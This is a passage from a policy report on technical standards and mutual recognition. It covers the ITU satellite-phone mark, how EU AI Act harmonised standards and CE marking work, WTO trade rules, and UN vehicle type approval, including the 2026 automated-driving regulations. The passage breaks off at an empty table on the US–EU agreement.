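The mark shows that at least one administration has approved the phone's design, that the network operator has accepted it and that the paperwork is complete. The ITU has repeatedly said that the mark "does not in any way imply a global type approval by the ITU", though a buyer might easily assume otherwise from the ITU's name on the phone.

This limit probably helped to make agreement possible. A global approval would have required many countries to change their laws to let an outside body decide what equipment people could use on their territory. Regulators would also have lost the freedom to add requirements. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for instance, combined its plans to implement the memorandum with extra protection for radio navigation. The ITU would have had to vouch for test results it had not produced. Because the mark was not a global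 approval, a government could sign and keep all its existing powers.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ivanek reported that developed countries' regulators were comfortable only with non-binding cooperation, but he wrote before the mark existed. The group adopted the sentence about global approval only in March 1998, five months after agreeing on the Arrangements. The voluntary nature of the whole scheme must therefore have mattered more than the sentence, which extended the same principle to the mark.

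The limit also made the mark less useful, because a customs officer cannot tell from it whether their own country allows the phone and has to consult the registry. Under the July 1997 draft in ITU's *Type Approval and Marking* (1997), the mark would have included the name of the satellite network, which an officer could have compared with a short list of authorised networks, but the final version dropped the name.

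### Few registrations and a failed market

By April 2016, the ITU had registered 85 types of satellite phone and similar equipment. Its 2016 report gives these yearly counts:

| Period | Registrations in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 5, 12, 6 | 23 |
| 2001–2004 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 |
| 2005–2010 | 3, 7, 3, 5, 6, 4 | 28 |
| 2011–2015 | 4, 2, 6, 10, 4 | 26 |
| 2016, to April | 2 | 2 |

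The 85 registered models could represent a large part of the market, even though an average of fewer than five a year seems low for a global scheme. Each registration covers a model, which a manufacturer may produce in any quantity. Most phones also work on only one network, and there have never been many networks.

The sharp fall after 2000 followed a commercial collapse. Iridium started its phone service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. ICO, another early signatory of the memorandum, filed the same month. Orbcomm, which carried data messages, filed in 2000 and Globalstar in 2002. Iridium's network had cost about $5 billion, and its new owners paid about $25 million for it.

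Orbcomm and Iridium were the first two low-orbit networks allowed to use the mark, according to RCR Wireless' *Orbcomm Registers with ITU Group as GMPCS-MoU Firm*. Iridium's early phones were bulky, cost about $3,000 and worked poorly indoors, while ordinary mobile networks were spreading quickly and starting to offer roaming. Better border rules could have brought in some extra customers but would hardly have saved these companies, so their failure is weak evidence against the agreement. It does mean that the scheme was never tested in the mass market that governments had prepared it for.

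### Did border crossings become easier?

The ITU's 2016 report concluded that the scheme had been "very successful" in helping phones to circulate across borders, but it gave no evidence about border crossings, such as how many travellers had got through without trouble. An undated ITU draft, *Global Mobile Personal Communications by Satellite (GMPCS)*, reaches the same conclusion in almost the same words, so it looks more like standard text than the result of an evaluation.

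A better test would be how many administrations have put the Arrangements into their national rules. The ITU is supposed to keep a list of them, but its report doesn't include the number. The number of signatories is a poor substitute. The ITU lists 176 signatories, but only about 80 are state bodies, and these represent fewer than half of its member states. China and Russia are not among those states, although the ITU says ministries from both countries commented on the draft.

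Some signatories were slow to act. The US State Department signed in March 1997, and the FCC proposed rules in 1999. The FCC did not announce the effective date of the rules in *Implement the Global Mobile Personal Communications by Satellite (GMPCS) Memorandum of Understanding* (2005) until February 2005. Three years after the memorandum, CEPT, the body of European telecoms administrations, was still using a recommendation, *Implementation of GMPCS MoU and Arrangements* (2000), to urge members to sign, implement the Arrangements and answer the ITU's letters.

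India restricts travellers' satellite phones even though a body within its telecommunications department signed the agreement in 2001. In a notice quoted by OSAC, a US State Department security body, the Indian government warns foreigners that it is illegal to use or carry Thuraya and similar satellite phones. According to Oneindia, India generally permits only services that use the Inmarsat network through the state-owned operator BSNL, and these require a licence or official clearance. India bans Iridium's phones even though Iridium was one of the first networks cleared to use the mark.

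Police still enforce these rules. On 19 April 2026, they detained two American tourists at Srinagar airport after finding a satellite phone in their luggage, according to Lokmat Times' *Two US tourists detained at Srinagar airport for carrying satellite phone* (2026). Outlook India's *US National Arrested A Srinagar Airport After Satellite Phone Found In Luggage* reported that one of them was then arrested. The Arrangements recommend that countries at least let visitors carry such phones without using them. Even countries that implement the Arrangements can leave out any provision, so India is not breaking a legal obligation.

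Other signatories also have bans. The manufacturer Garmin has named 14 places that prohibit satellite communication devices, according to the Free Press Journal. Five of them (Georgia, India, Sudan, Syria and Thailand) have a state body among the signatories. The other nine are Afghanistan, China, Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Vietnam. Garmin's list is advice to customers, not an authoritative survey of the law, and it may be out of date for some countries.

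Most travellers can now take a satellite phone to most places, and 14 is a small share of the world's countries. This access may not be due to the scheme alone, because other agreements had similar aims. In February 1997, 69 members of the WTO concluded an agreement on opening their telecoms markets, and 56 countries made commitments on satellite services. European administrations also adopted decisions on the free circulation and licensing of satellite phones. The memorandum may have helped willing countries admit phones by giving them a ready-made procedure, but it did much less to change the minds of governments with security objections.

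### The registry today

The registry is still online. The ITU runs its search page, which lists phones with the mark by manufacturer, network, model and country, along with each country's conditions for carrying and using them. The page gives no total, so it's unclear how many models have been added since April 2016. Travellers also have to rely on each administration to report changes in its rules.

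Companies continue to sign the memorandum. Apple signed in December 2023, about a year after it introduced emergency satellite messaging on iPhones. Skylo, which connects ordinary phones and other devices to satellites, signed in February 2025. Sri Lanka's regulator joined in 2021. Experts still maintain the technical documents, and ITU (2025) posted a working text for a revision of Recommendation M.1480 in October of that year.

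The ITU's legal department took over the project in 2011 but found that applications raised more and more technical questions. By 2016, the ITU had moved the work to its radio specialists and was considering whether the scheme should cover more kinds of satellite systems.

As more ordinary phones gain satellite functions, border controls will become harder to apply. Customs officers can confiscate a satellite handset from the occasional traveller, but they can hardly take every passenger's main phone. Governments that want to restrict satellite services will probably have to rely more on operators and phone makers to disable those services by country, which the 1997 Arrangements already asked operators to do.

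## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Technical standards, like the satellite phone memorandum, start out voluntary. They gain legal force when a law cites them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court uses them to judge a company's conduct. The EU relies on standards in this way for much of its product law and now does the same for AI. The first AI standards missed their deadlines, and critics dispute who should write them.

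### Laws, contracts and courts

A voluntary standard gains legal force most directly when legislators write it into law. EU law limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and requires manufacturers to measure both with ISO methods, so those methods determine which cigarettes comply. In the ISO tests, a machine smokes the cigarette. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the machine leaves tiny ventilation holes in the filter open, whereas smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips and inhale more. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the law. It ruled that the ISO methods bound manufacturers, who could get the texts from national standards bodies, but not the general public, because the EU had not published them.

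Legislators who cite a standard have to choose an edition. If they name a specific edition, the law may fall behind the technology. If they refer to whatever edition is current, a standards committee can change what the law requires without a vote in parliament.

More often, EU laws leave a standard voluntary but give companies a legal advantage for following it. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the result satisfies the law.

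Buyers can make a standard binding by contract. A hospital could require an AI supplier to keep logs in the form a standard describes, and sue if the supplier did not. Governments buy enough to influence whole markets this way. EU procurement law lets public buyers name a standard, but they must add "or equivalent" and consider bidders who meet the need differently. Since 1996, American law has required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, in both purchasing and regulation. A contract binds only those who sign it, but it works across borders without any agreement between governments, which makes it suitable for services supplied remotely.

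After an accident, a court may use a standard to decide whether a company took enough care. Following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a careful owner would have supplied them.

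The EU's new rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, including AI systems used over the internet. If an injured person shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Compliance with a voluntary standard is useful evidence for the maker but not a complete defence.

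The Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in 2016, in a case about crushed stone. The builder James Elliott Construction had used the stone under a youth centre in Dublin, where the floors and walls later cracked. The court held that the harmonised standard for the stone formed part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone had been fit for sale. Meeting a harmonised standard can therefore get a product onto the market without settling who is liable if something goes wrong.

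### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards mainly for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. AI safety components in products, such as those used in robot-assisted surgery, also count. A system built on a frontier model can be high-risk, although the model itself is not.

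Suppose the Canadian company with the frontier model also sells European employers an online service that ranks job applications. The Act's essential requirements would raise questions like these:

| Article | Requirement | A question for the ranking service |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Which applicants could it harm, and how much remaining risk is acceptable? |
| 10 | Suitable data | Did enough older applicants appear in the training data? |
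| 11–12 | Documentation and automatic logs | Can an inspector reconstruct last month's rankings? |
| 13–14 | Clear instructions and human oversight | Can a recruiter understand a ranking and overrule it? |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Can an applicant trick it with hidden text? |
| 17 | Quality management | Who checks a new version before release? |

The Act sets no numbers for any of these, so regulators in Spain and Finland could expect different answers. The harmonised standards are supposed to turn the questions into procedures and tests that everyone can apply the same way.

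### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, before the Act passed, the Commission asked two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects. These subjects cover most of the requirements in the table, plus conformity assessment. The Commission left out a third European body, ETSI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that this was because the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had gained too much influence there.

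CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and drafts pass through much the same stages as in ISO. During the enquiry, anyone can comment on a draft through a national body.

The European Commission advises JTC 21 but does not write the standards. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in the committee. They explain the law and try to catch problems early. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

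When a standard is finished, the Commission decides whether to cite it. It checks, for example, whether the wording allows arbitrary choices and whether different testers would get the same result. According to the Commission's public guidance, each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there. If the Canadian company followed a cited standard on logging, it would still have to show that its training data were suitable.

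Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully meet the law, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. If no adequate standard exists, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

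European committees can also build on international standards. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN try to avoid developing separate standards on the same subject. In the logging example in *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 adapts it to the AI Act and adds the annex that the presumption of conformity depends on. The Canadian company could then use much of the same logging design in other countries that adopt the international standard.

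This division of labour works only if both levels have the same purpose. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could not satisfy the Act's quality management requirement. It found that the two texts used "risk" in fundamentally different senses and that their management systems had fundamentally different purposes.

By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management (known in draft as prEN 18286). The others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated that month. Smith reported in June that the international standard on logging had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission cites a standard, not when the standards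 bodies publish it.

Standards for frontier models are further behind. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but by October the Commission had not requested any. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

### Conformity assessment and the CE mark

For recruitment and most other listed uses, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The Canadian company would check its quality management system, documentation and design against the requirements. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, enter the service in an EU database and apply the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the service first, so the mark would be based on the company's own assessment, much like the mark on a kettle.

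A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can choose to assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally has to use a *notified body*, an assessment organisation that a member state has designated. The standards are still voluntary, but a provider that ignores them generally has to pay for an outside assessment and wait for the result.

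AI in products that already have their own safety laws is generally subject to the procedures in those laws. The maker of an AI-guided surgical device, for instance, would normally have the AI assessed together with the device.

An online service has no casing on which to print a mark, so Article 48 provides for a digital CE mark on high-risk systems supplied digitally. Users must be able to find the mark easily through the interface they use to reach the system, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The ranking service could show the mark on its login page and link it to the declaration. Although the Act does not require it, a digital mark could also identify the exact version in use, which a printed mark cannot do for a product that changes.

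Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Canadian company could therefore describe in advance how it would retrain the ranking model and stay within that description. Replacing the underlying frontier model with a much more capable one would be harder to describe in advance, because the company would have to predict the effects of a model it might not yet have built.

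### Providers and assessors outside the EU

The Act, as amended in 2026, still covers foreign providers (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Those that supply high-risk systems must also appoint an authorised representative inside the EU, who keeps the documents and answers regulators' questions. This gives an authority somebody to contact when no importer has handled the product, but it does not put the company's data centres or engineers within the authority's reach.

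Article 39 allows assessment bodies in other countries to act as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with the country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. A Canadian laboratory could then assess a Canadian biometric system for the European market, but it would apply EU requirements. The provision would make no difference to the ranking service, which does not need an outside assessor. Article 39 is therefore of little use for remote AI services at present, but it would become more useful if the EU required outside assessment for more of them.

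### Late standards and postponed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. Most high-risk duties were due to start a year later, on 2 August 2026.

Providers could have tried to meet the law's requirements without the standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and perhaps redesign their systems once the standards came out. Providers of biometric systems would also have lost the option of assessing their own products.

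In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC were already using exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups could finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could go straight to publication without the usual final vote. These measures saved time by giving national members fewer opportunities to object.

That month the Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

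The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates its publication to 24 July. Publication came nine days before the old deadline, so companies had to keep preparing for duties that were about to disappear.

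The regulation's opening explanations, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attribute the delay to the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment systems as well as to the late standards. Together, these problems had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, some providers might have struggled to find a notified body.

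The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. She believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not solve that problem. The postponement could still help companies that accept the requirements and want to know how to meet them. But if the remaining standards come out in autumn 2027, companies will have only weeks to apply them before the first deadline. The Commission's original proposal would have guaranteed them an interval to do so, though not beyond the final dates.

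### Questions of rights in closed committees

Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with health and safety, such as the flammability of toys. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who say the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Critics doubt that engineers in private organisations should make the choices about rights that this involves.

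One test of fairness might require the ranking service to recommend the same share of men and women. Another might require it to reject the same share of well-qualified candidates in each group. If the two groups' measured qualifications differ, the service may be unable to pass both tests. An engineer can calculate the result of either test, but choosing between the tests means deciding what counts as discrimination.

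A standard could avoid the choice by requiring the company to examine its data for bias and record what it did. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process can make it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the example of a company that completes every required step while its system still causes harm.

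The observatory also objected to the committee's membership. It searched public profiles and other online material and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society organisations. Large companies can join several national delegations through their local branches. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar arguments and turned out to have the same manager.

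By contrast, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. Neither figure is very reliable. Corporate employees may be more likely to advertise their committee work online, and the questionnaire's detailed results are on a platform closed to outsiders. The totals are also a poor measure of influence, since a company that supplies the first draft may matter more than several experts who comment on it.

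The Commission argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also funds groups that represent other interests, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 a year to the European Trade Union Confederation for standards work in all fields. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality management and risk management, which weakens the claim that the largest companies control everything.

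Secrecy makes these claims hard to check. CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents circulate outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said something in a meeting without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. The Commission said that it held no record of the experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, with a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers.

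Standards bodies have usually charged for access to finished standards because they rely on the income. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). It relied partly on the crushed-stone case, reasoning that if a harmonised standard is part of EU law, people must be able to find out what it requires.

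In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint with the Ombudsman, arguing that the same principles should govern the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, committee minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission answered that the 2024 ruling did not apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission cites it. It also said that releasing the documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI companies altogether.

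In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public should have access to minutes and lists of participants. She found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, according to the Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of the standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how.

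The decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not settle whether private committees should decide such questions. The Commission is probably right that draft standards are not yet law, but the committees make their most important choices during drafting, when public scrutiny could still change them. Publishing the names of the experts' employers and a short record of disputed decisions would address much of the objection without giving away the text that the standards bodies sell.

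### Trade rules for products and services

Trade law gives international standards another kind of legal force by limiting how far governments can depart from them. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

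Peru used this provision to win a dispute with the EU over canned fish. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the standard as a basis for its law. It also ruled that the complaining country must prove that a standard would be effective and appropriate, which protects governments with good reasons for a different approach.

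The agreement on technical barriers expressly excludes services, which fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. That agreement contains no equivalent duty to base regulations on international standards. Its Article VI restricts technical standards only in service sectors that a country has promised to open, and only if the standards unreasonably undermine that promise. In judging compliance, a WTO panel takes account of the international standards that the country applies.

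WTO members planned to negotiate fuller rules on service standards but have not completed a set that applies to all members. In 2021, about 70 of them agreed on additional commitments among themselves. Under these commitments, governments should encourage their regulators to choose technical standards developed through open and transparent processes, but they do not have to adopt a particular international standard.

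The services agreement can still affect remote supply. Antigua and Barbuda, whose companies sold online gambling to Americans, went to the WTO to challenge American bans on it. In 2005, the Appellate Body found that the United States had promised to open this market and that the bans broke the promise. It accepted that such laws could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike in online betting on horse races. Antigua won because the United States had made a specific market promise and appeared to discriminate, so the case would be of limited help to an AI company whose only complaint was that a country had ignored an ISO standard.

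The legal position of an AI system can therefore depend on how it reaches the customer. If a Canadian company exports a medical scanner with built-in AI, the scanner is a product, and Canada could challenge EU requirements that were not based on a relevant international standard. If European hospitals send their images to the same AI system over the internet, they are probably buying a computer service, and Canada would have to show that the EU had broken a promise to open that sector. WTO members have never settled which agreement covers downloaded software.

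The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade in 2021, which allowed other governments to comment. This suggests the EU saw at least part of the Act as product regulation, but it does not establish that the agreement on technical barriers covers remote services. Enforcement is also uncertain under either agreement. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing, unless it has accepted an alternative procedure.

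The distinction could affect whether the EU has to defend its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. For AI inside a product, the EU might have to explain why the international standard was inappropriate for protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's finding about the different concepts of risk would support that defence. For the online ranking service, the EU might not have to defend the decision at all, because trade law puts much less pressure on governments to use a common standard for AI sold as a service.

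## Recognising another country's product approvals

Under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should accept each other's product checks "whenever possible", but each decides whether a foreign check is good enough. Governments that want a firmer promise negotiate recognition agreements, usually for one type of product at a time. Vehicle regulators have run such an agreement since 1958. The United States and the EU signed a broader one in 1998, but three of its six annexes stalled.

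### What a government agrees to accept

Suppose a Canadian kettle maker wants to sell in Japan. Japan could accept *test results* from a Canadian laboratory and still decide for itself whether the kettle meets Japanese rules. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one country tests a pesticide using agreed methods and quality rules, the other countries must accept the data, but each decides whether to allow the pesticide.

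Japan could go further and accept a Canadian body's *certificate that the kettle meets Japanese rules*. Neither country has to change its requirements, which makes this approach popular in trade agreements. But the Canadian body has to learn the Japanese rules, and the maker needs another certificate for each market with different rules.

If both countries adopt the same kettle rules, they can accept each other's *approvals*, and a maker needs only one approval to sell in both. This saves the maker the most work but requires the most from governments, which have to agree on the rules and then give up their own checks on kettles that the other has approved.

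For frontier AI, sharing test results would be the easiest of these to arrange while countries disagree about thresholds.

### The 1958 vehicle agreement and the E mark

The 1958 Agreement, which European governments concluded in Geneva, combines shared vehicle rules with mutual acceptance of approvals. It now has about 60 parties, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the United States, Canada or China. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes the rules, and each party chooses which to apply.

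A headlamp manufacturer can take a sample to the approval authority of any party that applies the headlamp regulation. The authority checks the test results and whether the factory can keep making identical lamps, then grants type approval. Every other party that applies the regulation must accept the approval. The lamp carries an E in a circle, with a number for the country that approved it, such as 1 for Germany, 4 for the Netherlands or 43 for Japan. If another country finds lamps that do not match the approved sample, it notifies the authority that issued the approval, which must get the manufacturer to correct them.

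A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes in a committee of the parties. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states, so it can block a regulation on its own. A regulation that passes the vote still fails if more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). With 60 parties, that would take 13 objections. A party that loses can still decline to apply the regulation, and one that already applies it can stop with a year's notice.

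The agreement has produced more than 180 numbered regulations, on subjects from tyres to cybersecurity. Authorities exchange the paperwork through a secure database, which held about 153,300 approvals at the latest count, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Only 23 authorities had uploaded any. The database is for officials, so regulators can use it to check each other's work, but buyers have no public registry there.

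Recognition can also depend on which version of a regulation an approval was granted under. GlobalAutoRegs notes that an authority may still grant approvals under an older version, but the other parties are free to reject them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid a stricter new rule by finding an authority that still used the old one.

Australia belongs to the agreement but does not issue type approvals itself. An emergency-braking standard from the Australian Government (2022) reproduces the technical text in an appendix but exempts manufacturers from the sections on approval and production checks. A country can therefore adopt the engineering rules without setting up the institutions that usually enforce them.

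### The 1998 agreement for self-certifying countries

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, writes the standards, tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls, but it does not approve models in advance. It therefore has no approvals to exchange with Europe, but joining the 1958 Agreement would have required it to accept European ones.

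The United States instead helped create a parallel agreement in 1998. That agreement has about 40 parties, including China, Canada and India, and many countries belong to both. The parties write *global technical regulations*, which contain requirements and test methods but no system of approvals, marks or recognition.

Any party can block a global technical regulation by voting against it. A party that votes in favour must start its domestic procedure for adopting the text but does not have to complete it. NHTSA explains in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country is expected to give its reasons in writing if it finds it cannot adopt the text. Countries can also keep their own stricter rules, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

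The 1998 Agreement has a stricter voting rule than the 1958 Agreement, even though the result is weaker. One explanation is that a party to the 1958 Agreement can vote for a regulation and then not apply it, whereas a government that votes in favour under the 1998 Agreement at least commits to trying to adopt it.

By June 2026, the parties had established 26 global technical regulations, about one a year. Some led to similar rules in many countries, such as those on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Others had little effect for years. The parties agreed in 2008 on how the front of a car should protect pedestrians, but NHTSA did not propose an American rule based on that text until 2024.

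### One rulebook for automated driving

Automated driving is the closest test so far of whether countries that use type approval and countries that use self-certification can write common rules for a product that AI controls. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum approved two nearly identical texts, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The texts cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including systems that may ask a person to take over.

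That vote completed Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 Agreement. UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 Agreement, must still get through the objection period, which began on 30 July and ends in late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January as the expected start date.

The drafting group had worked on the texts since 2019. Existing rules also needed changes because many assumed a human driver. A French representative presented 93 proposed amendments in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

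#### Safety cases in place of fixed tests

Traditional vehicle rules set a test and a limit, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. The new rules rely mainly on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system presents no unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can handle heavy rain blocking a camera's view. It would explain how the car detects the problem and pulls over, and support this with simulations, track tests and records from real roads. The assessor would check whether the simulations match the track results and whether the tested scenarios cover the conditions in which the car will operate.

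Under Regulation 185, a type approval authority assesses the case. Under the global technical regulation, each country decides who assesses it, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In both texts, the system is expected to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American manufacturers' trade association, supported adopting the global text but objected that it did not define the human driver or explain how to prove that a system is equivalent to one. The Alliance also criticised the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" as an absolute standard that no driver could meet. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so the United States would find it hard to adopt these provisions unchanged.

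The flexibility makes recognition harder too. Two competent assessors could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable, whereas two laboratories that measure the same stopping distance should get similar results. A shared guidance document is meant to reduce such disagreements. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance under which testing organisations would not need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the main laboratory standard (GlobalAutoRegs). A receiving country would then have to rely more on the approving authority's judgement of the testing organisation.

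#### Audits and software updates

The manufacturer must also run a *safety management system*, a set of procedures that covers development, production and use. Independent auditors inside and outside the company examine this system. After launch, the company must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record relevant driving data.

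The Alliance complained that the draft did not say how often audits should take place or whether one country would accept another's audits. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters still listed recognition of safety management audits as work for the next phase. Carmakers and suppliers also warned that month that requiring one authority to issue both the management certificate and the vehicle approval could force companies to have the same management system approved two or three times.

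Regulators must decide when a software update turns an approved product into a new one. UN Regulation 156 already sets out a general method for vehicles. The authority first audits how the manufacturer manages updates, and the manufacturer then assesses each one. An update that affects an approved feature needs an extension of the approval or a new approval. The manufacturer can release other updates without further approval. Inspectors can use the approved software's identification number to check which version a car is running.

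This works well if engineers can predict what an update will affect. It is harder if one AI model handles everything from recognising a pedestrian to turning the wheel, because retraining could change any part of its driving. The working group has postponed decisions on the thresholds for updates and the treatment of such "end-to-end" systems. In October, Japan proposed identifying the problems before writing requirements for them. The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company develops and changes its AI, partly to avoid approving each new model again.

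The UK has also asked whether a supplier could get its driving system approved separately from the car, so that several carmakers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. The UK paper warned that the requirements might be difficult to divide and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A frontier model inside another company's product would raise much the same difficulties.

The next working group holds its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

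#### The same text in three markets

François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told China's state news agency that the rules replace fragmented national approaches with a common framework (Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)). This is true of the concepts and much of the evidence a manufacturer has to prepare, but national laws will still differ considerably.

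Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after adoption. China is writing mandatory standards that build on the global text but contain more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and comments close in July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into binding regulations.

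A Chinese robotaxi maker could reuse much of its safety case in Europe, but it would still need approval from an authority in the 1958 system. A European maker entering the United States would have to certify its own car against American standards. The drafters have shown that the two legal models can share a rulebook for an AI-driven product, at least when the rulebook is built around evidence and procedures, but they have not made the two sides accept each other's decisions.

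### The US–EU agreement, annex by annex

Under the agreement that the United States and the EU signed in May 1998, each side kept its own rules. In most sectors, a body in the exporting country would certify products against the importing country's requirements. An American laboratory could, for example, certify radio equipment for the European market. Each of the six annexes began with a transition period so that regulators could gain confidence in the other side.

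| Annex | What each side would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
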